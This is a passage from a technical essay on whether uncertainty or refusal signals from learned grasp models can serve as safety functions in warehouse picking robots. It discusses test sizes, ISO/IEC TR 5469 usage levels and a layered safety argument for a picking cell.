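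Distribution shift is harder to deal with. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, it is typically impossible to verify how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. In a 2026 study by Sarowar and Kim, the most confident quarter of grasps failed 4.1% of the time on partly hidden objects, compared with 1.2% in easier conditions. In another 2026 study, the network by Ansari and colleagues wrongly accepted about four times as many unreachable grasps when the objects and their arrangement were new. A warehouse that measured these rates only in the easier conditions would have underestimated the rates in the harder ones by a factor of three or four.

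A separate detector for unusual inputs might give a warning, but Burton and Herd explain that its value is hard to prove because developers have to define what counts as unusual, collect enough examples of events that are rare by definition, and show that these inputs cause failures. They suggest dedicated tests with synthetic or altered data, a more restricted environment, and a simpler task. In their example, a system that has to recognise pedestrians could instead react to every obstacle. A picking robot could likewise keep its distance from everything in the bin, without having to recognise which objects are fragile.

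Monitoring the robot in use can reveal some shifts quickly. If it normally refuses 50 grasps in 1,000 but refuses 80 in 1,000 during one hour, the increase is probably not due to chance. However, a signal that wrongly indicates high confidence might leave the refusal rate unchanged, and warehouse staff would then notice the problem only from the damage. Suppose the damage rate rises from 1 to 5 per 10,000 picks. A rule that stops the robot once it has damaged four items within a batch of 10,000 picks has a 73% chance of stopping it in that batch, and a 2% chance of a false alarm at the old rate.

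Recalibrating on recent grasps can correct scores that have become too high, but it also changes the system that the warehouse tested. TR 5469 assumes that AI with any influence on a safety function learns only during development, so a signal that recalibrated itself during operation would not fit its scheme. Engineers would have to recalibrate it separately, test the new version and then install it. Burton and Herd add that the engineers should show that improving one property has not made another unacceptably worse.

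Mechanical limits on speed and force work even if every network is wrong. An arm moving at 5 centimetres per second has one hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 50. But a slower arm takes longer to do each task, and a force limit low enough for a paper cup may let a full mug slip. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it no longer adds anything.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists the handover to a human operator as a separate source of uncertainty, so calling a person is not a complete solution either.

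### What the experiments counted

Together, the experiments described so far provide little evidence about damage. Most count lifts rather than damage, and many are too small to support a low failure rate. The last column of the table gives the lowest failure rate each test could have supported at 95% confidence, given its size, if every grasp had succeeded, but all of these tests included failures.

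| Test | What counted as success | Grasps | Best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour and colleagues, real arm, berries 87% hidden | Picking a plastic berry | 5 | 45% |
| Lundell and colleagues, real arm | Holding the object still while turning it | 100 | 3% |
| Baek and colleagues, real arm | Grasping a pipe or box | 187 | 1.6% |
| Sarowar and Kim, simulation, grasps accepted by the conformal rule | Lifting the object 5 centimetres | about 2,190 | 0.14% |
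| Li and colleagues, Amazon fleet | Picking a package | about 1.16 million | 0.0003% |

Only the Amazon test was large enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it measured successful picks, and the robots used the score to choose between packages, not to refuse risky ones. *Stow* counted damage in 100,000 attempts but did not test an uncertainty signal. Its damage rate was 24 per 10,000, so a warehouse with a similar robot would have to prevent about 96% of the damage to meet the limit.

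Simulation could easily supply 30,000 grasps, but they would be evidence only about the simulated objects and failures. Under TR 5469, developers should check that a simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the relevant faults and agrees with real tests. The simulator Sarowar and Kim used left out neighbouring objects, so it could not show whether a grasp would break a bottle nearby.

In the missing experiment, a warehouse would run the same robot with and without the refusal signal, assign items to the two versions at random, and have people inspect the target and its neighbours after every attempt. If the damage rate is 24 per 10,000 attempts without the signal and the signal halves it, each version needs about 20,000 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That total of about 40,000 attempts is smaller than the number needed to support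 a claim that the damage rate is below 1 in 10,000 if even one item breaks.

### Can a learned signal carry a safety function?

A safety function is meant to keep equipment in a safe state, or return it to one, when a particular hazard arises. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report itself is less restrictive, and classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well developers can verify it.

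Usage Level A1, the highest, applies if the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions there. Usage Level C applies if the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. A refusal signal would be at Level A1 if the warehouse needed it to meet its damage limit, and probably at Level C if other measures already met the limit.

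The second scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional verification methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep networks usually belong to Class II or III, so developers have to show that suitable methods exist for their application.

One of the report's examples comes close to allowing a learned component to carry a safety function. A network on a mobile warehouse robot turns camera images into a depth image. Conventional software then applies a fixed rule to the resulting 3D scene and stops the motor if it finds a safety violation, so the network does not decide when to stop. The network is at Level A1, and the report treats it as Class II because developers can identify methods for verifying each required property. They still have to define a correct output, match the network's performance to existing standards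 for safety sensors and decide how much test data is enough.

TR 5469 does not rule out a learned safety function, but a confidence value does not qualify as one just because it tends to be lower for bad grasps. TR 5469 mentions dropout, ensembles and other uncertainty measures as possible inputs to a monitor, and says that confidence needs careful calibration before it can be treated as a probability.

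TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements that a product could meet. Its multi-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add such requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project entry for Part 1, describes that part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI includes conventional safety functions that protect against failures of a system using AI. ISO has already published a comparable document for road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

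DIN SPEC 92005 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) deals directly with uncertainty estimates. It defines terms, compares methods and gives general requirements for developing and using the estimates. A consortium wrote it for machine learning as a whole, so a warehouse could use it to specify and document its signal but would still have to work out which errors matter for its own goods. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers conventional functions such as the protective stop. It is meant to protect people, so meeting it would not show that a robot rarely damages goods.

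### A layered argument for one picking cell

Suppose a picking cell handles mugs and cartons, proposes 1,000 grasps an hour and makes 2% bad ones. Its owner accepts one damaged item per 10,000 grasps. The argument that the cell meets this limit could combine several layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock rules | Keep bare glass out of mixed bins | Stock records and spot checks |
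| Conventional speed and force limits | Make unexpected contact gentler | Contact tests on the most fragile permitted items |
| Low carrying height and padded surfaces | Make drops less harmful | Drop tests with unpackaged mugs |
| Refusal signal | Stop most bad grasps before the arm moves | Catch rate for each kind of failure on current stock |
| Slip sensing at the fingertips | Detect a weak grip before the robot lifts the item high | Trials with heavy, wet and greasy items |
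| Inspection and a stopping rule | Detect changes in the damage rate | Inspections with a known detection rate |

Suppose the first three layers reduce the chance of damage from a bad grasp to 1 in 1,000. Even without the refusal signal, the cell would then damage 0.2 items per 10,000 grasps, a fifth of the limit. A signal that catches 80% of bad grasps would lower this to 0.04, but the safety argument would not depend on it, so the signal would have the supporting role of Usage Level C.

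The owner should test the cell with the refusal signal and the slip sensor switched off. If the cell damages 0.2 items per 10,000 grasps, it has about an 87% chance of passing the test of 63,000 grasps that allows two damaged items. The owner can still record the signal's scores during the test and learn which of the grasps it would have refused held anyway. The test must use the permitted mix of goods, and the owner must repeat it if a new product could break more easily than those tested.

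Suppose the owner has to keep bare bottles in the bin, and one bad grasp in 20 now causes damage. Without the signal, ten in every 10,000 grasps would cause damage, so the signal would have to catch at least 90% of the harmful grasps and continue to do so as the stock changes. It would then be at Usage Level A1, and the owner would need evidence about transparent objects, shared camera faults and new products, which a good average success rate does not provide. Putting the bottles in a separate bin would be much easier to justify than relying on the signal.
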